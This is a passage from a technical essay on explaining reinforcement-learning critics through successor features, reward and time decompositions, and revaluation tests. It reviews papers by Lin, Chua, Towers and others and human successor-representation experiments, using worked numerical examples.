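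If the auditor restricts the features, the regression can recover the old reward by luck. Suppose that "being at the goal" is the only feature, so ψ is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at the key and 1 at the goal. If the regression uses only the start and the key, a weight of 1, which matches the old reward, fits both perfectly. Adding the goal, where the critic's value is now 0, lowers the best weight to 0.59, which fits none of the three states. Neither regression could have put any reward on the key, because the auditor didn't include a feature for it.

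### Fresh episodes or the original buffer

Step 3 leaves open which transitions to use, and the two sources answer different questions. Let $\hat P$ hold the transition frequencies in the buffer, with the greedy action taken at each next state. A tabular fit on the buffer converges to the solution of

$$H = I + \gamma \hat P H$$

If the learning rate shrinks and no actions tie, a belief map trained on the same fixed buffer converges to the same entries as the post hoc fit. In that sense, at least, the fit is faithful to the training history as well as to the value.

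Suppose again that someone locks the door between the key and the goal after training. The two sources then give different implied rewards as well as different visits.

| Transitions from | Start's row | Value from real rewards | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original buffer | (1, 0.9, 0.81) | 0.81 | 1 at the goal |
| Fresh episodes | (1, 9, 0) | 0 | 0.09 at the key, on every step |

On fresh episodes, the fit that reproduces the critic's 0.81 describes an agent that is paid for standing in front of a locked door. All the numbers are right, since 9 × 0.09 = 0.81. The trouble comes from pairing values learned in one environment with visits from another. (The goal's implied reward is undetermined in the second row, because the agent no longer gets there.)

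Fresh episodes are also of limited use for explaining why the agent avoids something, because they contain no examples of it. Forcing the mistrained blackjack agent to hit on 15 would supply some, but ψ would then show the game's real odds, whereas a fit to the buffer shows the certain bust that the critic predicts. We can see the mistake only by comparing the two fits, which use the same policy and rewards and differ only in the transitions.

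Many agents keep only their most recent experience, so the final buffer covers only the last part of training, and values learned earlier may rest on transitions that have been overwritten. With a neural critic, the equality fails even if the buffer keeps everything, for the same reasons as with deep belief maps. Fitting to the buffer still matches the critic's experience more closely than fitting to fresh episodes, but the auditor has to measure the remaining mismatch.

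### Predictors added to an existing agent

Tsuchiya and colleagues train a separate critic for each type of accident and describe their method as entirely post hoc. They say the critics can be trained alongside the agent or afterwards. In their experiment, they trained the critics and the agent together over 1,500 episodes of three steps each, and they list efficient training after the agent is finished as future work. The 3.5% and 9% gaps reported earlier therefore come from critics that learned while the agent was still changing.

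Training them afterwards would have an interesting property. Each added critic uses the agent's own value for the next state as its target, so with a frozen agent the weighted average settles at

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, Q_c(s',\pi(s'))\right] = Q_c + \delta$$

This method misses the agent's value by one residual, whereas successor features with real rewards miss it by Mδ, which accumulates the residuals over the entire future. This method matches more closely because it leaves more of the value unexplained. In the chain one episode after the reward disappears, it would break down the start's value into "moves to the key, worth 0.81 after discounting". That matches the agent's value exactly because the residual at the start is zero, so the problem would be visible only to someone who examined the key itself.

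The same property may explain another of Tsuchiya and colleagues' results. They also compared the added critics with the agent's own critic after 500 and 1,000 episodes, averaging over five runs, and found no substantial difference even though training was incomplete. Targets taken from the agent's critic would keep the two close whether or not that critic was any good. The intermediate checks were still useful because they showed changes that a fit made only at the end would have missed. After 500 episodes, the agent didn't yet prefer the even split of 15 cars per area, and the breakdown showed a very low value for accidents in area 1, which an even split can't fully cover. The values for two other accident types varied a lot between runs and rose later, and by 1,500 episodes the agent preferred the even split.

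*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* fits its event predictors post hoc. Ruggeri and colleagues first trained a taxi's policy by Q-learning for 500,000 steps, then trained a predictor for each of six events for 5 million steps. The events were picking up, dropping off, refuelling, running out of fuel or making an invalid move, getting stuck in traffic, and moving. The taxi took random actions 20% of the time while gathering data for the predictors, so they also cover actions that the policy would not take.

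Each predictor learns how many times its event will happen within the next h steps, for every h up to 30. The estimate for h steps moves towards

$$o + Q_{h-1}(s',\pi(s'))$$

where o is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the count for h − 1 steps from the count for h steps gives the probability of the event at step h. Because every count bootstraps only from a shorter one, an error can't feed back into the estimate it came from, as it can when ψ bootstraps from itself. The researchers prove that the tabular version converges if every state-action pair keeps recurring and the learning rates shrink suitably.

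They measured accuracy on the states that came up in 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole evaluation ten times. Whether the small average errors reported earlier are good enough depends on the rewards, because each error in ψ is multiplied by its reward weight. The penalty for a failure is 100 points. For the actions the policy chose, the mean squared error in the predicted probability of failure was 0.000004, so the typical error is about 0.002, or 0.2 points, which hardly matters. The worst error averaged 0.17, or 17 points, which is more than the 10 points for picking up the passenger and could reverse the apparent reason for an action.

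In one of their examples, the taxi is low on fuel, and the policy moves south towards the passenger although the predicted chance of running out at step 6 is about 50%. Moving east would lead the taxi to refuel first. The predicted rewards are higher for going south, mainly because the refuelling trip is longer and loses more reward, while the risk of failure ends up about the same.

The comparison with exact probabilities shows that the predictors accurately reflect the policy. The researchers didn't compare the predictions with the Q-values that produced the policy, although their design would allow it because each event has a fixed reward. One would multiply the probabilities by the rewards, discount each step by the critic's 0.99 (the predictors use no discounting), add up the results and subtract $Q_c$. The sum would leave out everything after step 30. If rewards are no larger than 1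 in size, no value can exceed 100, and the paper's bound on the missing part is 74 at this discount. Most taxi episodes end sooner, but in the example that starts with 9 units of fuel, the drop-off comes as late as steps 23 to 29, just inside the horizon.

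## Critics built or retrained to produce the decomposition

Fitting a decomposition to a trained critic does not change the critic, so the agent's behavior does not depend on whether the fitted numbers are right. A critic can instead be built to compute its value from the decomposition. It first predicts what will happen and then computes Q from those predictions, so changing a prediction changes Q and possibly the agent's action.

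### Embedded self-prediction

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built such a critic from two neural networks. A person first chooses features F(s, a) that mean something in the environment, such as fuel use or a safe landing. The first network outputs a vector of general value functions, X(s, a), which predicts the discounted total of each feature under the agent's own greedy policy. The second, the combining network C, turns the vector into a value:

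$$Q(s,a) = C\big(X(s,a)\big)$$

The definition is circular, because X predicts the greedy policy, the greedy policy depends on Q, and Q depends on X. Lin and colleagues handle this with target networks, as in ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN). Each learning step draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and uses it for two updates:

$$\text{target for } C(X(s,a)):\quad r + \beta\, Q'(s',a^*)$$

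$$\text{target for } X(s,a):\quad F(s,a) + \gamma\, X'(s',a^*)$$

The primes mark the target networks, a* is their greedy action, and β is the discount for rewards, which can differ from γ, the discount for features. The first update changes only the parameters of C, and the second only those of X. Training therefore can't reduce an error in the value by distorting the predictions.

For a version with tables in place of networks, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the optimal one and the predictions come as close as desired to the true totals. The proof requires the target tables to stay fixed for long enough between updates, and it is an open question whether the result holds if they change at every step. It also requires features rich enough that state-action pairs with the same predictions have the same value. For example, "being at the key" is not enough as the only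 feature if we add a window one step from the goal to the chain of start, key and goal. The predicted number of visits to the key is zero at both the window and the goal, but their values are 0.9 and 1.

A feature can be rich enough and still leave out something a reader would expect. Suppose the only feature in the original chain is 1 for every step. With γ = 0.9, the predictions are 2.71 at the start, 1.9 at the key and 1 at the goal, and C(x) = (1 − 0.1x) / 0.9 turns them into exactly 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If we added a shortcut from the start to the goal, this critic would value it more highly than the original route because the predicted number of discounted steps would be 1.9 instead of 2.71. The explanation leaves out the goal but describes the critic correctly. An agent with this critic would also prefer a trapdoor that ended the episode at once, until further training corrected C.

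### Splitting a preference between predictions

Explaining why the agent prefers action a to action b means dividing the difference in Q between the predictions. If C is a weighted sum, each prediction contributes its weight times the difference between its values for the two actions. For other functions, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method originally designed to score how much each input matters to a network's output. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for b to those for a, and averages the slope of C along the way:

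$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b + \alpha(X_a - X_b)\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i\,(X_{a,i} - X_{b,i})$$

Suppose C multiplies two predictions, which are (2, 3) for action a and (1, 1) for action b. The values are 6 and 1, a difference of 5. The slope for the first prediction is the second prediction, which averages 2 along the line, and the slope for the second averages 1.5. The contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1.5 × 2 = 3, which add up to 5. (With a real network, Lin and colleagues approximate the integral numerically, so the sum is exact only up to that approximation.)

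They call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in value. More than one way of dividing the difference can meet this condition. If we raised the first prediction from 1 to 2 and then the second from 1 to 3, the contributions would be 1 and 4, which also add up to 5. The straight line is a reasonable convention, but when C is not a weighted sum, the size of each contribution depends partly on the path chosen.

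The full list of contributions is hard to read when there are many features, so Lin and colleagues highlight the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and −4, this set contains only the 5, because 5 alone outweighs the −4.

### Performance and accuracy in three domains

Lin and colleagues tested the design on cartpole, on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and on Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built inside StarCraft 2. They trained each agent ten times and compared it with ordinary DQN agents.

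| Domain | Features | Performance | Prediction error during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Time in safe regions, or changes in position and angle, plus how the episode ends | Indistinguishable from DQN by the end | Rose sharply, then fell sharply |
| Lunar Lander | Distance, speed, tilt, leg contact, engine use, safe landing | Indistinguishable from DQN by the end | Fell throughout |
| Tug of War | 17 or 131 features, mainly damage by type of unit | As good as DQN or better, with nearly 100% wins for the 17-feature version | Fell throughout |

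The early rise in cartpole occurs because an untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, leaving little future to predict, and prediction gets harder as the agent improves. In Tug of War, one of the comparison agents had the same two networks but no training on the features, and it consistently failed to learn with 17 numbers between the networks. Lin and colleagues attribute this failure to the narrow bottleneck, so training those 17 numbers to predict something specific seems to have helped the agent learn as well as helping people understand it.

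To measure accuracy, they simulated taking each possible action from a set of test states and then following the agent's policy, and compared the resulting feature totals with the predictions. The test states came from running the policy, so the low final errors apply to situations the agent normally gets into. Two of their most interesting explanations concern situations the agent doesn't normally get into.

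In the first, a cart close to the right edge of the track correctly pushes left, and the largest contribution comes from the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state, putting the cart close to the left edge. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation now relied on the pole's angle. They concluded that the agent hadn't learned how much the left boundary matters, presumably because it had rarely been there. In the second, a Tug of War agent faced an unfamiliar opponent that was attacking in the bottom lane. The agent had enough money to defend, but bought a single building and lost. The largest contribution to this choice was the damage it expected its own units to do in the top lane. The agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

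These cases show why we need to separate soundness from accuracy. By design, the critic uses its predictions to compute every preference, including the one in the mirrored state, but only running the agent can show whether those predictions match the future. In the Tug of War example, the first network may have predicted too much damage in the top lane, or the combining network may have given an accurate prediction too much weight. Comparing the predicted damage with the damage in the rest of the game would show which fault occurred. X needs more training in the first case, and C in the second.

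Soundness also doesn't extend to how the predictions are made. Both networks are ordinary neural networks, so the design doesn't show how the first one computes its prediction for a safe landing. Lin and colleagues left user studies for later work.

### Successor-feature agents

A successor-feature agent has the same structure with the simplest combining function, Q = ψ·w. It doesn't need integrated gradients, because each contribution is a component of ψ times its weight. If people supply the features, training can move every component of ψ towards its own target, as in the second update above. But when the agent receives only camera images, it usually has to learn φ, ψ and w together.

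The standard loss for doing this is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\phi(s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a') - \psi(s,a)\right\|^2$$

With φ fixed, this loss trains each component of ψ to match its own bootstrapped total. If training can change φ too, the network can make the loss exactly zero by outputting the same feature vector c in every state and setting ψ to c / (1 − γ) everywhere. This is called representation collapse. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proves that this solution exists and shows the collapse in a two-room grid world. The successor features of different states became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity approaching 1, and the agent performed poorly.

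A collapsed ψ is perfectly accurate but useless as an explanation. For example, if a feature is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, ψ correctly predicts a discounted total of 100, but the feature doesn't distinguish any state from another.

To avoid the collapse, Chua and colleagues dropped the standard loss and used two others:

$$L_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r - \phi(s')^\top w\right)^2, \qquad L_\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'}\psi(s',a')^\top w - \psi(s,a)^\top w\right)^2$$

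The first loss trains only w and treats φ as fixed. The second loss trains ψ, and also trains φ through the layers that ψ and φ share. A constant φ no longer gives zero loss, because it can't predict rewards that vary. When the researchers let the first loss change φ as well, learning got worse.

But, as noted earlier, such a loss depends on ψ only through ψ·w, so its gradient with respect to ψ(s, a) is a number times w:

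$$\nabla_\psi L_\psi = -\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'}\psi(s',a')^\top w - \psi(s,a)^\top w\right) w$$

When ψ is stored in a table, every update moves it along w, and its component perpendicular to w keeps its initial value. The earlier chain with a penalty of 1 at the key is an example. Its features are "at the key" and "at the goal", so w = (−1, 1), and ψ starts at zero.

| State | Value | ψ learned from the value error | Correct ψ |
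|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.09 | (0.045, −0.045) | (0.9, 0.81) |
| Key | −0.1 | (0.05, −0.05) | (1, 0.9) |
| Goal | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

The rewards and values are exactly right, so both losses are zero. But the learned ψ for the start state predicts a negative number of visits to the goal, even though the agent reaches it every time.

Chua and colleagues state that their method ultimately produces true successor features. Their proof shows that the gradient of L_ψ is approximately the gradient of the standard loss projected onto w. This implies that correct successor features minimise the new losses, since a projection is zero whenever the full gradient is. It doesn't imply that whatever minimises the new losses is correct, and the table is a counterexample. A deep network is less constrained than a table, because changes in shared layers affect all components and w itself changes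 during training, but nothing in the loss pushes these extra changes towards the correct totals.

To test what ψ contains, they also trained a non-linear decoder to reconstruct the exact successor representation of a small grid world from ψ. The decoder's error was low both from the agent's own viewpoint and from a view of the whole grid. This shows that ψ contains enough information to work out the occupancies, but not that ψ is the occupancies. The wrong vectors in the table would pass the same test, because the three states have three different vectors and a decoder could learn which correct row goes with each. Chua and colleagues also report that ψ correlates well with the successor representation, which is better evidence, though a correlation ignores scale. Lin and colleagues used the direct test, which is to run the agent, add up each feature and compare the total with the prediction.

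The method earned at least as much reward as a DQN agent and several other successor-feature agents in grid worlds and three-dimensional rooms, and more than its rivals on simulated robots. Agents trained with extra losses on their features, such as one for reconstructing the next image, often did worse. Chua and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agent doesn't need the standard successor-feature loss. But anyone who wanted to read ψ as an explanation would need to restore that loss and prevent the collapse another way.

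Value errors are also a poor guide to choosing φ. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proves that, for two families of random rewards, the average size of the Bellman residual depends only on the number of linearly independent features, not on which features they are. For these rewards, interpretable features would have the same average residual as uninterpretable ones, provided both sets have the same number of linearly independent features.

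In 2026, Chua and colleagues applied the same two losses to agents in drifting environments, so their method has the same gap in what the losses determine. The agents keep several copies of the parameters of ψ, arranged in a chain from fast to slow. Only the fastest copy learns from the value error, and each copy moves towards its neighbours. On a simulated humanoid whose mass kept changing, applying the chain to ψ gave higher returns than applying it to Q-values when the changes were moderate or severe, but lower returns when they were mild.

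The slow copies can also make ψ differ from the agent's real future, because they keep pulling the fast copy towards parameters learned when the body was heavier or lighter. The researchers also added an attention mechanism that weights each of the slower copies, and they present the weights as a way to interpret the agent. The faster of these copies got the most weight. The weights show how much each timescale contributes to the value, but not which states the agent expects to visit.

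### A critic that writes its predictions

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic's numerical output with text. Its critic is a language model that reads an action, predicts in a few sentences what will follow, and judges whether the action was the best one. To bootstrap, the model combines the observed next step and its own prediction of what follows that step into one description. The critic then learns to produce that description before the next step is observed.

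Hong and colleagues prove that a critic trained this way encodes successor features. But the proof assumes that combining the two texts makes the model internally add the current state's features to the discounted representation of the future. That is the successor-feature update itself, so the proof can't be evidence that the model performs it. Hong and colleagues argue the assumption is natural because the prompt asks for such a combination, but they admit their assumptions are difficult to ensure in practice.

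Their experiments show that the text contains information about value. On simulated customer-service tasks, a separate language model converted each critique into a probability of success. The table gives the share of the variance in outcomes that each critic explained on 100 held-out runs.

| Critic | Retail tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language critic before training | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Language critic after training on retail tasks | 0.33 | 0.26 |
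| Scalar critic trained on the same retail tasks | 0.41 | 0.28 |

This comparison tests a critique's judgement about success, but not the events it describes in reaching that judgement. A critique could correctly predict failure while describing the wrong cause.

The text is also less closely tied to the agent's decisions than the predictions in Lin and colleagues' critic. During training, a critique leads to a revised action, which the policy learns to produce directly, so the finished policy acts without reading a critique. When a critic writes out its reasoning before its prediction, that reasoning also may not be how it reached the prediction. The model writes the training targets after seeing what happened next, so Hong and colleagues have it rewrite the reasoning as if it had inferred the outcome.

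### Temporal Reward Decomposition

Towers and colleagues split the critic's value by time step, a method they call Temporal Reward Decomposition. The agent uses this decomposition to choose actions, adding up the critic's outputs across time steps for each action and taking the one with the highest total.

The first output is trained towards the reward just received. Each later output except the last is trained towards the discounted value, at the next state, of the output one place before it, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away then. The last output covers all rewards beyond the horizon, so its target is the discounted sum of the last two outputs at the next state.

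Towers and colleagues tried the simpler method of training only the sum of the outputs, as for an ordinary critic, and found that the outputs did not converge to the expected rewards. The reason is probably the same as for ψ. A sum is a dot product with a vector of ones, so the error in the total changes every output by the same amount. In the chain with a reward of 1 at the goal, three outputs that started at zero would settle at (0.27, 0.27, 0.27) for the start state. The correct outputs are (0, 0, 0.81), which have the same total but also show when the reward arrives.

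They used published DQN agents for three Atari games, each as the teacher for a new agent with the extra outputs. The new agent trained for a million steps on the teacher's replay buffer, then for four million steps of its own play. An added loss term penalised it for departing from the teacher's policy. The scores below come from a single training run per game, with 25 future steps.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
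|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The retrained agents scored 3% to 13% higher. One run per game is too few to show that the decomposition improves play, but there is no sign that it harms play. In wider tests with three runs per setting, the agents approached their teachers' scores regardless of the number of outputs. Training was about 10% slower.

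The outputs form a readable timeline of expected rewards. In one Space Invaders example, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, and in one Breakout example, it expected one about every fifteen. These intervals fit how often an agent can hit an alien or a brick. The researchers could also see which parts of the screen affected a particular predicted reward, whereas an ordinary critic mixes these influences together. In Breakout, the predicted reward for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks.

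Their main numerical check compared the total with the original agent's Q-value, and the two became close during retraining. But the example with three equal outputs shows that the total can be correct even when the timing is wrong. Checking the timing would require comparing each output with the rewards that arrive at that step.

### When the retrained agent has different reasons

Towers and colleagues want to understand existing agents with little extra work, but the timeline describes the retrained agent. It may not describe the original, even though their scores and Q-values are similar, because two agents can score the same, choose the same actions and even have the same values for different reasons.

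The mistrained blackjack agent shows how this can happen. Suppose it holds 15 while the dealer shows a 6, and it sticks because its few recorded hits all went bust. Someone then retrains it to output the probabilities of winning, losing and going bust, first on the old buffer and then in real games. After enough real hits, the new agent predicts that hitting will go bust slightly more than half the time. It still sticks, because a dealer showing a 6 is quite likely to go bust. Both agents correctly stick, but the new agent's explanation doesn't contain the mistake that someone examining the old agent would be looking for.

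Copying the policy makes this harder to notice. The penalty for departing from the teacher keeps the new agent's actions close to the teacher's even where its predictions have changed, so matching behaviour is partly a product of the training method. Training on the old buffer passes on some of the original's experience, but the buffer holds only what the original kept, and the new agent then adds four million steps that the original never had.

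A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the retrained agent in place of the original, so that the explanation comes from the agent that makes the decisions. The similar scores are a good reason to accept the switch. Agents built this way from the start, like those of Lin and colleagues, don't have the problem because there is no original for the explanation to misrepresent. Replacing the agent doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why an existing agent caused an accident. In that case, the retrained agent's timeline is a hypothesis about the original, and the investigator has to test it on the original.

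## Testing whether a decomposition reflects the critic's computation

The easiest check on a decomposition is to multiply it by the rewards and compare the product with the critic's output. A match shows that the decomposition reproduces the critic's value, but not that the individual entries are right, because the comparison gives only one equation for a row with one entry per state. In the chain of start, key and goal, where only the goal has a reward, the row (1, 0, 0.81) passes even though it leaves out the key.

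Even a meaningless row such as (7, −3, 0) gives the right product once someone changes its last entry to 0.81, so the strength of a match as evidence depends on how the map was made. If an investigator learned the successor features and reward weights without looking at the critic, and the product still matches at thousands of states, then the critic is probably accurate for this policy. If the investigator adjusted the weights until the product matched, as with the implied reward, the match isn't evidence of anything.

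The investigator can detect the missing key by comparing rows of the map. Each row should equal a marker for the current state plus γ times the next state's row. The key's row is (0, 1, 0.9), so the start's row should be (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0.9, 0.81) = (1, 0.9, 0.81), and (1, 0, 0.81) fails. But this check uses the environment's transitions and doesn't use the critic. A belief map from a half-trained critic also fails, even though it accurately reflects the history. For example, after three episodes with a learning rate of 0.5, the start's row was (0.875, 0.45, 0.10125), but given the key's row at that point, the check requires (1, 0.7875, 0.405).

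### Running the agent

Rollouts test whether the map matches the agent's behaviour under the policy. The investigator runs the agent many times from the same starting state, adds γ^t for each visit to a given state at step t, and compares the average over runs with the map's entry for that state. This checks every column, including those for unrewarded states. Precise estimates can take many runs. If the agent visits a state in half of the runs, and at most once per run, the standard error of the average is at most 0.05 after 100 runs and at most 0.01 after 2,500.

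Rollouts can't test anything else about the critic, because it affects them only through the choice of greedy action, or not at all if the agent has a separate actor. For example, doubling all the Q-values would leave the visits unchanged, so the map multiplied by the rewards would give half the critic's new output.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things an explanation of an agent can address: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and its predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often confused them. In their terms, rollout counts describe outcomes, while a critic's value is a prediction. A map that matches the rollouts therefore explains the critic's prediction only if that prediction is right, and people often want a critic explained because they suspect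 its predictions are wrong.

### Changing the reward

Suppose the key now also gives a reward of 1, so the rewards are (0, 1, 1). The correct row for the start gives 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, but the row without the key still gives 0.81. Changing the reward therefore exposes an error that couldn't be detected with the original rewards.

The critic's value for the start also stays at 0.81 until further episodes carry the new reward back, so the map has an ability that the critic lacks. Someone who took the map as a description of how the critic works would wrongly predict that the agent will turn towards a new reward as soon as it appears.

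Psychologists have used this difference to work out what people store when they learn a route to a reward. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish the three main candidates by what each one discards. A model-free learner, like an ordinary critic, keeps only values. A successor representation keeps expected visits but discards the individual transitions behind them. A model-based learner keeps the transitions and computes values when it needs them. The table shows how each should respond after seeing a change only in the later part of the route.

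| Learner | New reward on the usual route | New connections between states | New reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice |
| Successor representation | Adapts | Keeps its old choice | Keeps its old choice |
| Model-based | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |

The last column is called policy revaluation because the best action at a later state changes. A successor representation fails in this case because it predicts almost no visits to states that the old policy avoided. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that earlier versions of successor features resemble model-free learning because the states they learn predict only the optimal policy.

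Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments on this in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In the first, 58 people each played 20 games. Each game had two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and people learned which starting picture led to more reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In some games the researchers had swapped the two rewards, and in others they had swapped the connections, so that each middle picture led to the other sequence's final picture. Both swaps reversed which starting picture was better. People then rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them lead to the new outcomes.

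People changed their preferences more after the rewards were swapped than after the connections were. A purely model-free learner wouldn't change in either case, and a purely model-based one would change equally in both. But people still changed their preferences much more after a swap of connections than in control games where nothing had changed, so a successor representation can't fully explain the results either. Momennejad and colleagues fit the results well by combining it with model-based planning. People also took longer to answer after a swap of connections, which fits the idea that they were planning more.

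A simpler explanation is that people plan step by step but learn about new rewards faster than about new connections. The second experiment tested this by adding policy revaluation, in which people only have to learn about a reward. Participants moved through rooms in a castle, and 88 of the 115 learned the task well enough to be included. More of them switched correctly after a new reward on the usual route than after a new connection or a new reward off the usual route, and the last two didn't differ significantly. If people failed to switch only because they learn slowly about connections, they should have had no trouble with the reward off the usual route.

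Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a much larger online study of 520 people, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. Of these, 130 were low-risk drinkers who did the task in a setting unrelated to alcohol. They adapted well to new rewards on the usual route, and after the connections changed they switched no more often than in the control condition. But they adapted just as well to new rewards off the usual route, which the 2017 participants had found hard.

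One explanation is that their map recorded visits under random choices. Suppose the doors in the left room lead to rewards of 15 and 0, and the doors in the right room lead to rewards of 30 and 0. Someone who learns this will go to the right room. Then the reward behind the worthless door on the left rises to 45. A map of that person's usual behaviour has no visits to this door, so the left room's value is still 15 and the right room's is still 30. With a map based on opening doors at random, the left room's value is 30 and the right room's is 15, so the person correctly switches to the left. Both maps fail if the doors start leading somewhere else.

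The rival explanation, a planner that learns slowly about connections, predicts the same results. Musial and colleagues think a map based on random choices is more likely, but they say their data can't settle the question. The map fitted the data somewhat better, and people answered faster after a change of connections (the reverse of the 2017 result), although a planner would have had more to work out. Musial and colleagues also simulated learners that used a successor representation. These produced the expected pattern only if they discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting they failed every kind of revaluation, so a learner can fail these tests and still be using expected visits.

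It can also pass without using them. A model-free learner that replays its memories between the change and the test could carry the new reward back to the start one step at a time. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) studied whether replay does this in humans, using a revaluation task with 24 people. Deep Q-learning agents routinely replay old transitions, so an investigator has to turn off the replay buffer to run a revaluation test on one.

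### A revaluation test for critics

An ordinary frozen critic can't pass a revaluation test unless the agent can see the reward, for example as a price tag on the goal. Otherwise the critic's inputs don't include the rewards. A more informative test lets the critic learn only at the state whose reward changed, then measures how its values at other states change.

The result could vary between critics because, as Russek and colleagues explain, the ordinary bootstrapped update can produce either inflexible or flexible behaviour, depending on the critic's input. For example, one linear critic for the chain might receive a marker for the current state, while another receives the current state's row of M and so computes its value from expected visits. After both have learned the right values, the goal's reward doubles to 2, and each critic makes one update, at the goal, with a learning rate of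 1.

| Critic's input | Input at the start | Learned weights | Start's value before | Start's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State marker | (1, 0, 0) | (0.81, 0.9, 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Row of M | (1, 0.9, 0.81) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.81 | 1.62 |

The update changes only the last weight from 1 to 2 in both critics. In the critic that looks up a marker, this weight is the value of the goal and affects no other state. In the critic that receives expected visits, it is the reward at the goal, so every state's value changes in proportion to its expected visits to the goal.

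Unlike reconstruction and rollouts, this test can examine the critic's computation. It also covers unrewarded states, because the investigator can put a new reward on one of them. In a neural network, however, an update at the goal may change the start's value just because the two states look alike. The size of the change helps to show whether resemblance caused it. If the reward at the goal rises by 1, the value should rise by 0.81 at the start, by 0.9 at the key, and not at all in a room from which the agent never goes to the goal, however much that room resembles the goal.

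### The model implicit in a linear critic

Another approach is to look for signs of expected visits inside the critic. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) showed that linear value approximation is equivalent to a form of linear model approximation. This seems to imply that every linear critic contains a model of its environment, so the algebra is worth going through.

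Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the states, and let the critic's values be Φw. Assume that training visits all states equally often, as it does in the chain. Bootstrapping settles where the Bellman residual has no component along any feature:

$$\Phi^\top\left(r + \gamma P\Phi w - \Phi w\right) = 0$$

Now fit two linear models by least squares, one that predicts the next state's features from the present ones and one that predicts the reward:

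$$P_\Phi = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top P\,\Phi, \qquad r_\Phi = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top r$$

Multiplying the first equation by $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ and rearranging gives

$$w = (I - \gamma P_\Phi)^{-1}\, r_\Phi$$

This has the same form as V = Mr, with the fitted model in place of the real transitions and rewards. Fitting the model first and then planning with it would give exactly the critic's final weights.

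But the derivation doesn't require the model to be accurate or the critic to have computed it. Suppose the chain has one feature, equal to 0.81 at the start, 0.9 at the key and 1 at the goal. The critic learns w = 1, and all its values are correct. The implicit model has $P_\Phi$ = 0.661 and $r_\Phi$ = 0.406, so it predicts that the feature shrinks to about two thirds of its size at every step and that the reward is always about two fifths of the feature. Both predictions are wrong. At the start, the model predicts that the feature will fall to 0.54 and that the reward is 0.33, when the feature actually rises to 0.9 and there is no reward.

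The values come out right because the errors cancel. Parr and colleagues derive a relationship between the model's errors and the Bellman residual, which in this notation is

$$\delta = (r - \Phi r_\Phi) + \gamma\,(P\Phi - \Phi P_\Phi)\,w$$

At the start, the reward error is −0.328 and the discounted feature error is +0.328, so the residual is zero. Because the equivalence holds for any linear critic that has reached its fixed point and has no redundant features, it can't show whether a critic uses expected visits.

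The result partly extends to deep critics. Song, Parr and colleagues (2016) point out in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning* that deep critics typically have a linear output layer, so the earlier layers can be treated as constructing features. An investigator could record the activations that feed the output layer, fit $P_\Phi$ to them, and compare its predictions with the activations that actually follow. This would show how good a model those features support. The comparison would apply to the critic's own values only if the output weights had reached the fixed point for those features, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

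### How value learning shapes a critic's features

A critic's features could still come to contain information about future states as a side effect of training. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study how this happens by treating training as a continuous process. For a table of values V, starting at V₀ and heading for the true values $V^\pi$, the solutions for bootstrapping and for Monte Carlo learning are

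$$V_t = V^\pi + e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_t = V^\pi + e^{-t}\,(V_0 - V^\pi)$$

Both errors shrink to zero, but P appears only in the solution for bootstrapping. Suppose there are two rooms with no rewards, and the agent stays put with probability 0.9 and changes rooms with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the initial values are 1 and 0. With bootstrapping, the values at t = 10 are 0.21 and 0.15. The second room's value has risen because part of the first room's initial value has spread to it along the transitions. By t = 50, the two values are almost equal, at about 0.003. With Monte Carlo learning, the second room's value stays at 0.

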